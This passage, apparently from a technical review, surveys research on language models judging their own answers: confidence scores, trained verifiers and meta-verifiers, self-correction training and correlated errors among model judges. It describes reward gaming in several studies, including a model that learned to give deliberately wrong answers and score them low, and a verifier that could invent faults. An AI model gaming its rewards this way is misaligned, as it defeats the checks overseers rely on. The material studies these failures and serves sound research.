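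### Why confidence can't pick the best attempt

If the scores indicate which answers are right, the scaffold could use them to pick from the attempts at a problem. Cao and colleagues tried this by choosing the attempt with the highest answer score. Accuracy was 44.0%, no better than with a single attempt.

Answer scores varied much more between problems (standard deviation 0.270) than between attempts at the same problem (typically 0.048). This is probably because the score mostly reflects how hard the problem seems, which doesn't change between attempts. Another model might recognise a hard problem just as easily, so the scores needn't involve privileged access.

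A small example shows how a score can do well on one job and fail at the other. Suppose a model makes four attempts at an easy problem, gets three right, and gives every attempt 0.9. It makes four attempts at a hard problem, gets one right, and gives every attempt 0.3. There are 16 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher score in nine, the scores tie in six and the wrong answer has the higher score in one. The AUROC is

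$$\frac{9 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 6}{16} = 0.75,$$

which is about what Sonnet achieved. Yet for either problem, choosing an attempt by its score would be pure guesswork.

Even tiny differences can rank answers correctly, so the small spread within a problem doesn't prove that the scores are useless there. Sonnet also had its earlier scores in the prompt when it rated a retry, which may have pulled the later scores towards the earlier ones. The failure of the highest-scoring attempts is more direct evidence against the scores, although it comes from only 100 questions. Cao and colleagues reasonably hide the scores from the call that makes the final choice.

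### Separate agents for monitoring and criticism

*MetaCrit* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from Nelson and Narens, but assigns monitoring and control to separate model calls. The first call writes an answer. A "monitoring agent" assesses whether the question has a single objective answer, and a "control agent" criticises what the others have written. A fourth call combines these outputs into a final answer. All four calls run for every question, so nothing in the system decides whether to retry or stop.

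The agents' names are also misleading. The control agent only adds more criticism, and the fourth call decides what to do with it. In the paper's equations, the monitoring agent receives the first answer, but the published prompt includes only the question. If the agent receives only the question, its assessment is more like a score given in advance than a check on the answer.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, MetaCrit scored 94.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its score fell to 75.3% without the monitoring agent and to 76.6% without the control agent. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, removing either agent lowered the score by less than two points. The monitoring prompt includes a check for whether a question has a settled answer, and some TruthfulQA questions don't, so the agent may have helped mainly by providing a hint that suits this benchmark.

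Hou and colleagues attribute 27 of the 48 errors on TruthfulQA to agents agreeing on the same plausible but wrong answer. Their example is a question about where fortune cookies originated, to which the correct answer is that nobody knows for certain. The monitoring agent's output noted that the origin was debated, but the first call and the control agent both favoured the United States. The fourth call received the monitoring agent's output and still went with the majority.

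## Training the critic into the generator

MetaCrit spreads judgement over more calls. Other researchers have instead tried training the generator to judge and correct its own work. Critique-Coder was one such attempt, but it was trained on programs from another model and couldn't pick out the best of its own programs. One earlier system and some later ones were trained on the model's own output.

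### Learning to use a second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini models to answer each problem twice. In the second prompt, they warned that the first solution might contain an error, without revealing whether it did. They used known answers to compute the reward during training, but the model had no access to those answers afterwards.

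Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections failed in two ways. The model learned to fix the mistakes in the stored examples but got worse at fixing its own, which had changed during training (*distribution shift*). It also learned to give the best first answer it could and then hardly change it (*behaviour collapse*). One version scored 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

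Ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed too. On the training problems, a right first answer that stays the same earns as much as a successful correction. The researchers' method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps first attempts close to the original model's. In the second stage both attempts earn a reward, and the second attempt also earns a bonus of

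$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is ideally greater than 1. Repairing an answer earns the bonus, and breaking one incurs a penalty of the same size.

The table gives percentages of all problems. Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash for MATH and Gemini 1.0 Pro for HumanEval.

| Benchmark and model | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
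|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, original | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

On MATH, the model's second attempt scored 11.2 points lower than its first before training and 4.4 points higher after it. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

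Correction also beat voting alone when both used 32 solutions per problem. Voting alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, correcting each one once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

The bonus could reward the model for getting its first answer wrong. If training credits the first attempt with everything that follows, two right answers earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $1 + \alpha$, which is more when $\alpha$ is above 1. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this, since first-attempt accuracy on MATH was 60.0% with or without the bonus. Other systems that reward a model for judging itself have had similar problems.

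### Checking the checker

SCoRe needs problems with known answers. A mathematical proof often has no final answer to check, and even a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, therefore trained a model to grade proofs and used its grades to train a generator (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025).

The *verifier* reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults and scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs of competition problems. The verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the mathematicians' score and $s'$ is the verifier's.

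This reward depends only on the score. Given a flawed proof, the verifier could describe a fault that isn't there and still earn the full reward for a score of 0. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. It learned from mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses. The verifier's reward then became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}},$$

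where $R_{\text{format}}$ checks the layout of the response and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms multiply, a correct score with invented faults now earns little.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality figures come from the meta-verifier, and the verifier was trained to score well with it, so the real improvement may be smaller. Other systems divide this work between separate agents. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another validates them.

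A meta-verifier filters out false alarms but doesn't look for faults that the verifier missed. To catch those, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, they gave the proof that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, they gave the proof a score of 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. They retrained the verifier on these labels as the generator's errors became harder to find, and in the last two rounds the automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. Spot checks showed good agreement with experts.

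### Rewarding an accurate grade

When the generator had to write a proof and grade it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. It could improve a proof when it received the verifier's criticism, so its weakness was in monitoring. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \times R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

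Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score $s$ for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $Z$ is the generator's written self-assessment, which the meta-verifier rates. A sound proof with an accurate assessment receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the generator scores it 0 and describes its faults accurately, but receives 0 if the generator scores it 1.

When a model is trained on both an answer reward and a self-assessment reward, the balance between them matters. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained on their plain sum learned to give obviously wrong answers and score them very low.

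If right answers and right verdicts earn equal rewards, a model can earn more by giving an obviously wrong answer and scoring it low than by seriously attempting the problem. Suppose, for simplicity, that each earns 1. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ and judges its answer correctly with probability $q$ expects $p + q$ from a serious attempt, while an obviously wrong answer with a low score earns exactly 1. At $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.7$, the serious attempt earns only 0.9 on average. With DeepSeek's weights, it earns 0.32 and the obviously wrong answer earns 0.24. At the same $q$, the serious attempt remains better unless $p$ falls below about 9%.

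The vision-language researchers fixed the problem by calculating the two rewards separately and applying each to its own part of the text. *$V_1$* (2026), which also trains one model for both jobs, warns of an "Empty Solution Loop". If the model practises judging pairs of wrong solutions, it may start writing empty solutions because they are easy to judge.

### Which results used extra calls

Shao and colleagues tested the final model in three ways:

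| Test | Use of calls | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 school-competition problems | One attempt | DeepSeek's verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Up to eight attempts in sequence | DeepSeek's verifier | Average score rose substantially with more attempts |
| IMO 2025 | Large search | Mathematicians | 5 of 6 problems solved |
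| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Large search | Mathematicians | 4 of 6 solved, and part of another |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | Large search | Mathematicians | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

The first test was the only one in which the generator did all its judging within a single call. The grader in that test came from the same process that trained the generator to satisfy a verifier, so the comparison with other companies' models favours DeepSeek.

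In the second test, the scaffold stopped when the model gave its own proof a perfect score. Picking the one of 32 proofs that the model scored highest also beat the average. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, couldn't use confidence scores to identify the best attempt at a problem. But DeepSeek's verifier again graded the proofs, and any mistake it shares with the generator would look like good self-assessment.

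The contest results are the strongest because people checked them, but they also relied most on the scaffold. The search began with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 separate analyses of each proof, which took 4,096 judging calls before the first revision. In each round, the scaffold kept the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, and had the model write 512 revisions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. If every revision also received 64 analyses, one round took over 33,000 calls.

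The same weights generated and checked the proofs, so training had put both skills into one model. The scaffold still controlled which proofs to keep and when to stop. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks, and on unsolved problems the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

### A verdict after every step

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) integrated the critic more closely into the generator. Its model, which has 1.5 billion weights, writes one step of reasoning, then a short criticism of it and a score of 1 or 0, then the next step. The model first learned this format from 5,056 examples with criticism by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded right answers and final verdicts that correctly judged whether the answer was right. The reward for the verdict affected only the criticism, much like the fix for the vision-language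 model.

Average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks rose from 41.2% to 48.4% after training. The trained model scored 48.5% with a prompt that turned the criticism off, so writing the criticism didn't help it solve problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the answers might explain the whole rise.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the criticism adds so little because it repeats doubts already raised in the model's reasoning. While working out the odds of a lottery, the model proposed a shortcut and immediately wrote "Wait, no". The criticism that followed was that the shortcut was invalid.

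The verdicts are somewhat useful to a reader. The model accepted 89.8% of its right answers and rejected 42.6% of its wrong ones. Without the reward for accurate verdicts, it rejected only 21.2% of its wrong answers. But because the model still accepted 57.4% of its wrong answers, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only $0.898/0.574 \approx 1.6$. If half of all answers were right, 61% of the accepted ones would be right.

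Xu and colleagues also compared the model's verdicts on individual steps with those of seven separate process reward models. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of the shares of right and wrong steps it labelled correctly, so this score is low if either share is low. The built-in critic scored 67.4%, and the best separate model, with 7 billion weights, scored 65.9% even with a threshold tuned to each benchmark. However, the labels came from GPT-5-mini, and the steps were much shorter than those the separate models normally judge. Xu and colleagues caution against reading the result as a direct win.

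A built-in critic is cheaper to run. By their estimate, it halves the memory needed compared with a separate critic of the same size.

### Keeping the verifier in a separate call

Google DeepMind instead kept the critic separate from the generator in Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser, each of which makes its own calls to a Gemini model. The Verifier can approve a solution or send it back, and solutions with minor faults go to the Reviser (Google DeepMind, 2026). The loop ends when the Verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out.

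Feng and colleagues separated verification from generation because the model, when shown the final solution without the reasoning behind it, recognised flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may reward guessing and bluffing, or that a long line of reasoning may make a wrong solution look more likely to be correct. The second explanation would also apply to a critic trained into the generator, since it reads its own reasoning as it judges.

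Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems and returned no solution to one of them. Gemini Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, scored lower with the same base model at every amount of computing tested. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60%, and over 82% of those answers were right. Feng and colleagues consider it useful that Aletheia sometimes gives up, because this saves mathematicians from checking bad proofs. They also say, in a passage that InfoQ (2026) quotes, that Aletheia makes more errors than human experts even with its verifier.

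DeepMind's choice isn't unusual. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), mathematical agents increasingly rely on repeated generation, critique and revision.

### The argument for metacognition of one's own

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that external loops can't support agents that keep improving. They focus on how an agent learns, which is one level above how it answers a question. They define *metacognitive learning* as assessing one's abilities, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating whether the plan worked. It is *extrinsic* if a mechanism designed by people makes these decisions and *intrinsic* if the agent makes them. Since people build every agent, the distinction depends on whether the agent controls the learning while it takes place.

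Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that keeps improving will meet new tasks and domains. A fixed loop that works in one domain may fail in another, and people then have to redesign it.
2. A fixed loop rests on assumptions about the agent's abilities. As the agent improves, those assumptions fail. In particular, its ability to produce answers may outgrow the loop's ability to judge them.
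3. Sustained and general improvement therefore requires the agent to run these processes itself, at least in part.

Their main supporting example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that did better when it chose its own next tasks than when it followed a curriculum designed by experts. They call such observations preliminary and say the hypothesis needs systematic study. They also reject full autonomy, because an agent without outside guidance might get stuck or drift from human values.

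DeepSeekMath-V2 is still extrinsic by this definition. The model has a critic in its weights and grades its own proofs, but it doesn't control its own learning, because researchers chose the problems, wrote the grading rules and decided when to retrain. SCoRe and Stepwise Think-Critique are extrinsic for the same reason.

The premise about new tasks holds up fairly well. SCoRe and Stepwise Think-Critique both needed known answers for training, and DeepSeek needed mathematicians' grades and rules specific to proofs. None of these would carry over directly to judging an essay. But training the critic into the generator doesn't solve the problem. The critic in Stepwise Think-Critique rejected 60.3% of wrong answers on one competition benchmark but only 21.9% on Minerva. In one Minerva problem, it accepted a conversion of 3 megaparsecs to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million.

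Direct evidence for the premise about outgrowing a judge comes from image generators. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) took a model that can both create and interpret images and trained it to create images that its own interpreting part scored highly. They tracked quality with a panel of three separate scoring models. In one version, the judge was a frozen copy, and the correlation between its scores and the panel's on the generator's images fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as training changed the generator.

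In the other version, the judge shared the weights being trained, so training the generator also damaged the judge. Its AUROC on a fixed set of good and bad images fell to 0.630, while the frozen judge's stayed at 0.812. Scores on an independent test of whether images match their prompts fell by 9.4 points with the shared judge and 7.6 with the frozen one.

An obvious reply to Liu and van der Schaar is that people can update an external judge too. DeepSeek retrained its verifier in every round. Aletheia's Verifier and Generator call the same base model, so a better base model improves both. With a newer version of Gemini, Aletheia's score on the olympiad problems rose from 93% to 95%. The two premises therefore count against fixed judges, whether internal or external.

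Liu and van der Schaar object that external updates are detached from the agent's own experience and leave the work to people. DeepSeek's automatic labels weaken that objection because they came from the generator's latest proofs and required no human grading in the last two rounds. People still designed the procedure, but automating it further wouldn't require the generator to contain its own critic.

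But updating the critic works only if it brings in new information. When Chen and Pan retrained their frozen judge on its own labels, its agreement with the panel recovered briefly and then fell again, and the peaks dropped from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. Locking the judge and having the panel score one image in 16 fixed most of the problem. DeepSeek's labels also came from its own models, but they combined many analyses with a second check, and the verifier had first been trained on mathematicians' grades. That may be why the labels held up, or two rounds may have been too few for a decline to show.

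### The same critic inside and outside

A critic trained into the generator is harder to inspect, and the scaffold can't replace it without replacing the generator too. Further training on the task may also change how the critic judges. When the verdict is part of the generator's response, each response gets only one, whereas DeepSeek's search could collect 64 verdicts on one proof.

We don't know how much accuracy this loses, because none of these studies compares one trained critic in both positions. Chen and Pan come closest, but they varied whether the judge changed during training, and both their judges scored finished images. Aletheia and Deep Think share a base model, but Aletheia also has a reviser, extra prompts and the option of giving up. Xu and colleagues compared different critics.

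DeepSeekMath-V2 would be well suited to the test. Its final model can grade a proof either at the end of the response that contains it or in a fresh context, and mathematicians could score the same proofs. Khullar and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that models rated code more accurately in a fresh context. Those models hadn't been trained like DeepSeek's, which is rewarded for grading itself as strictly as a separate verifier would, so we don't yet know whether such training closes the gap.

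## What a model knows about its own answers and what a second model adds

A generator may have access to signs of its own mistakes that a second model lacks, while a second model may help because it makes different mistakes. Researchers have measured both advantages, and both look smaller than a designer might hope.

### Predicting one's own mistakes

If a model has privileged access to its own correctness, it should predict its own mistakes better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which have the same number of layers and the same width. Both models answered exam questions from MMLU. The researchers then trained each model to predict which of its own answers were right and, separately, which of the other model's were. The prediction was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked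 whether an answer was correct. In one version the predicting model saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the full response. The table gives the AUROC.

| Predictor | Whose answers | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

With the response available, Qwen was the better judge of both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scores 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scores 78.3%. We can test for privileged access by averaging the two self-prediction scores and, separately, the two cross-prediction scores. This cancels out the difference in strength because each model appears once in each average. With only the question, the average is 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for cross-prediction.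 With the response, self-prediction averages 0.813 and cross-prediction 0.830. Neither difference suggests that a model has much useful information about itself that the other lacks.

Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy, which was 77.6% when Llama predicted its own correctness from the question and 78.2% when Qwen predicted Llama's. Accuracy is less informative than AUROC here, because a predictor that always answered "yes" would have scored about 78%.

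The pattern was similar for five smaller models that had no training in prediction. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, but its lowest AUROC was on its own answers, at 0.794, compared with at least 0.819 on the other models' answers. Gemma3-4B's lowest AUROC, 0.587, was also on its own answers.

Training on other models' answers can help a model predict its own mistakes. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on its own right and wrong answers, and another on those of eight models, including Qwen3-8B. The second copy predicted Qwen3-8B's mistakes better, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. It had about eight times as many examples, but most were about other models and would have been of little use if the skill depended mainly on private information.

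### What agreement between models can hide

A comparison over all questions could miss private information, because models tend to get the same questions right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for private information with *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states (its internal activity as it processes text). They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

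To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, researchers trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and others on the hidden states of other models reading the same question. All the probes used hidden states from the end of the question, before the model had written an answer. If Llama's hidden states contain private information about its correctness, the probe trained on them should predict most accurately.

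Over all questions, a probe on a model's own hidden states generally had no advantage over a probe on another model's in predicting how the first model would do. Only Gemma's own probe had an advantage, and only on factual questions. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so they may represent questions better.

Gemma and Llama were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe that perfectly detected whether Gemma would be right, without any information about Llama, would therefore also predict Llama's results correctly on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe on Llama's own states might pick up private information and still do no better.

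Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes but tested them only on questions where the two models disagreed. On facts, each model's own probe now beat the best outside probe, with an advantage of about 5%. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe closed:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}.$$

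The differences in AUROC are small. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-weight model, Gemma's advantage on the trivia questions was 0.034, or 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own, so even the better probe was close to guessing. The figures are averages over layers, and the advantage reached 0.081 with the best layers.

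The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, Gemma is right exactly when Llama is wrong, so any sign of Gemma's success is misleading about Llama's. The perfect Gemma probe in the example would be wrong about Llama on all 20 disagreements. The result is good evidence that hidden states contain information specific to each model, but it overstates how much a scaffold would gain from using the model's own probe on an ordinary mix of questions.

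The advantage did not appear for mathematics, even where the models disagreed. On one of the two mathematics sets, the outside probes often did better, although each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 questions in that set. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is visible in the problem itself. The advantage on facts was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a memory.

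Most of these results come from models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The 32-billion-weight model showed the same general pattern, but far larger models might not. The probes read only the question, so they can predict whether a model is likely to succeed but can't detect a mistake it makes partway through its answer. A trained probe can also extract information that the model itself may not use when it reports its confidence.

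Studies of other kinds of self-prediction disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanation of an answer helps predict its behaviour more than an explanation from an unrelated model that gave the same answer. Both papers are about how a model behaves, so neither settles whether a model has private information about whether its answers are right.

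### The arithmetic of a second opinion

A second model doesn't need access to the first one's states if it can catch its mistakes. How many it catches depends on how often both are wrong together. Suppose each model gets a share $e$ of questions wrong, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. Counting an error as 1 and a right answer as 0,

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - e^2}{e(1-e)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e).$$

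If two models each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), both are wrong on $0.1^2$, or 1%, of questions. If the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong on $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09$, or 5.5%. The second model is then wrong on 55% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 10% when the errors are independent.

This matters most for a critic that checks an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing results. It accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. If it makes a different mistake, it still raises an objection, though for the wrong reason. Suppose that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The outcomes per 100 questions are:

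| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, answer accepted | 81 | 85.5 |
| Only the critic wrong, false alarm | 9 | 4.5 |
| Only the generator wrong, error caught | 9 | 4.5 |
| Both wrong with different answers, error caught | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Both wrong with the same answer, error missed | 0.6 | 3.3 |

The correlation multiplies the missed errors by 5.5. It also halves the false alarms, because the critic now makes fewer mistakes on questions that the generator gets right. A designer who judged critics mainly by false alarms could therefore prefer the one whose mistakes are most like the generator's.

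Correlated errors remain a problem even when both models are more accurate. If each model errs on only 1% of questions, independent errors coincide about once in 10,000 questions. With a correlation of 0.5, they coincide about once in 200, so the second model catches only about half of the first one's errors.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

The 60% in the example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

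When two models both get a question wrong, they can be expected to give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. But this can't easily explain the most extreme cases. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a connection between them. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

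Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as right answers. It underrated more accurate models, because their right answers counted as mistakes whenever the judge was wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are both right 90% of the time will agree often even if they have nothing else in common. Their measure, called CAPA, is

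$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement, based on the probabilities the models give to each option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the expected rate, which is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means complete agreement.

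Suppose two models each put all their probability on one of four options and are right 80% of the time. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on $0.2 \times 0.2 / 3$, or 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.653. If they actually agree on 85% of questions, then $\kappa_p$ is $(0.85 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653)$, or about 0.57.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and the judge's scores. After the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored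 higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

### Similarity and capability

Both papers found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found greater similarity in the more accurate groups. In the Helm data, Kim and colleagues found that shared errors were more strongly associated with accuracy than with having the same developer. On the other leaderboard, the developer and the architecture mattered more than accuracy.

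Newer models seem to continue the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20. Between frontier and open models, the error correlation was 0.07.

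Each frontier judge was 92% accurate and made only about 32 errors, so the estimate is rough. Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause of the pattern, and wrong labels could explain a good part of it. When a label is wrong, two excellent judges will both choose the better response and both be marked wrong. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and two judges each err independently on 5% of pairs. Measured against the labels, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.40. A weaker judge that errs independently on 34% of pairs would have a correlation of only about 0.08 with either of them. These error rates are invented, but the 0.08 is close to the measured 0.07, and the 0.40 accounts for much of the measured 0.56.

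Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing up to 10% of them at random. This barely changed the correlation among the open models, but those models make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels hardly matter. Wrong answer keys may also account for part of the trend that Kim and Goel found, since they cause a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. Shared errors probably do grow with capability, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

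Adding more judges helps surprisingly little when their errors are correlated. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their average vote carries about as much statistical information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which gives an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only $1/\rho$, or 2.6 votes.

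The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli included many items on which people disagreed, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings. The panel of nine models did no better than its best member, with 72.0% correct against 71.8%, and on two similar datasets it did worse. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so if a scaffold stopped at unanimous verdicts, about one in 11 of those verdicts would still be wrong.

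### Why an outside signal is different

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested critics directly by pairing 12 models as solvers and verifiers. Models were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it came from themselves or from another model in the same family. Verifiers from other families helped more, but their advantage shrank the more their own solutions resembled the solver's. Strong reasoning models gained the least from verifying their own work and the most from a verifier in another family.

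A critic can find an error by looking for a specific fault, without solving the whole problem again. In the averaging function from the introduction, it could check what happens with an empty list and find the division by zero, even if it would have written the same line. But the critic still has to check that case, and two models with similar training may both miss it.

Running the function avoids this dependence. Python raises an error on an empty list regardless of what any model has learned, so the generator's misconceptions don't bias the result. But if the generator writes the tests, as in Reflexion, the tests may omit the same cases it overlooked in the code. Wrong code can also pass the tests, which matters more when a scaffold retries until something passes.

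### Which judge suits which task

The case for judging an answer from inside the model is strongest when the task is to recall a fact and the scaffold must decide whether to look it up. One model may have memorised the present-day province where Mu Sheng was defeated, and another may not. A model's hidden states could help predict whether it knows the fact before it answers. However, the measured advantage is small, and using it requires access to those states, which companies that sell a model as a service don't usually provide. Once the scaffold has looked up the fact, the source is better evidence than the model's confidence.

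An outside model makes more sense for mathematics, logic and code that nobody can run. Ashuach and colleagues found no private information about mathematics that an outside model would miss, and a stronger model may be able to solve problems that the generator can't. If only the generator's own model is available, a fresh context can make it judge its work less leniently but can't fill gaps in its knowledge.

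Choosing the outside model involves a trade-off between how accurate it is and how much it differs from the generator. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a vote among the three frontier models was right on 93.3% of the RewardBench pairs. A vote among 11 frontier and open models was right on 91.5%, although the errors of the larger panel's members were far less correlated. On a set of pairs about safety, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A designer would need to compare candidates on labelled examples of the actual task. That takes many examples, because 100 answers from a generator that errs 10% of the time contain only about ten errors to test a critic on.

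When an outside test exists, it should usually determine whether an answer is correct. A second model can still suggest what to test, because it may think of cases the generator missed even if it shares half of the generator's blind spots. For the averaging function, it could propose an empty list, a list with one number and a list of very large numbers, and the scaffold could run all three. A bad suggestion would waste only a little computing time, as long as the scaffold finds out whether the function crashes by running it in Python rather than by asking the second model.

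## Whether the model or the whole system has the self-knowledge

When a scaffold runs the averaging function on an empty list and detects the crash, an engineer might say, "This system knows when it is wrong." That sentence could make any of three claims:

1. The weights carry information about errors, so the model's internal activity differs between questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong.
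2. A single call can report that information, for example as a confidence score.
3. The assembled system acts on errors, for example by retrying.

Any one of these can be true without the others. Ashuach and colleagues used probes to find information about errors in models' hidden states, but this doesn't show that the models can report it. In *MIRROR*, models that received their own test scores hardly changed their behaviour. The scaffold with the averaging function acts on an error that Python raised and no model noticed.

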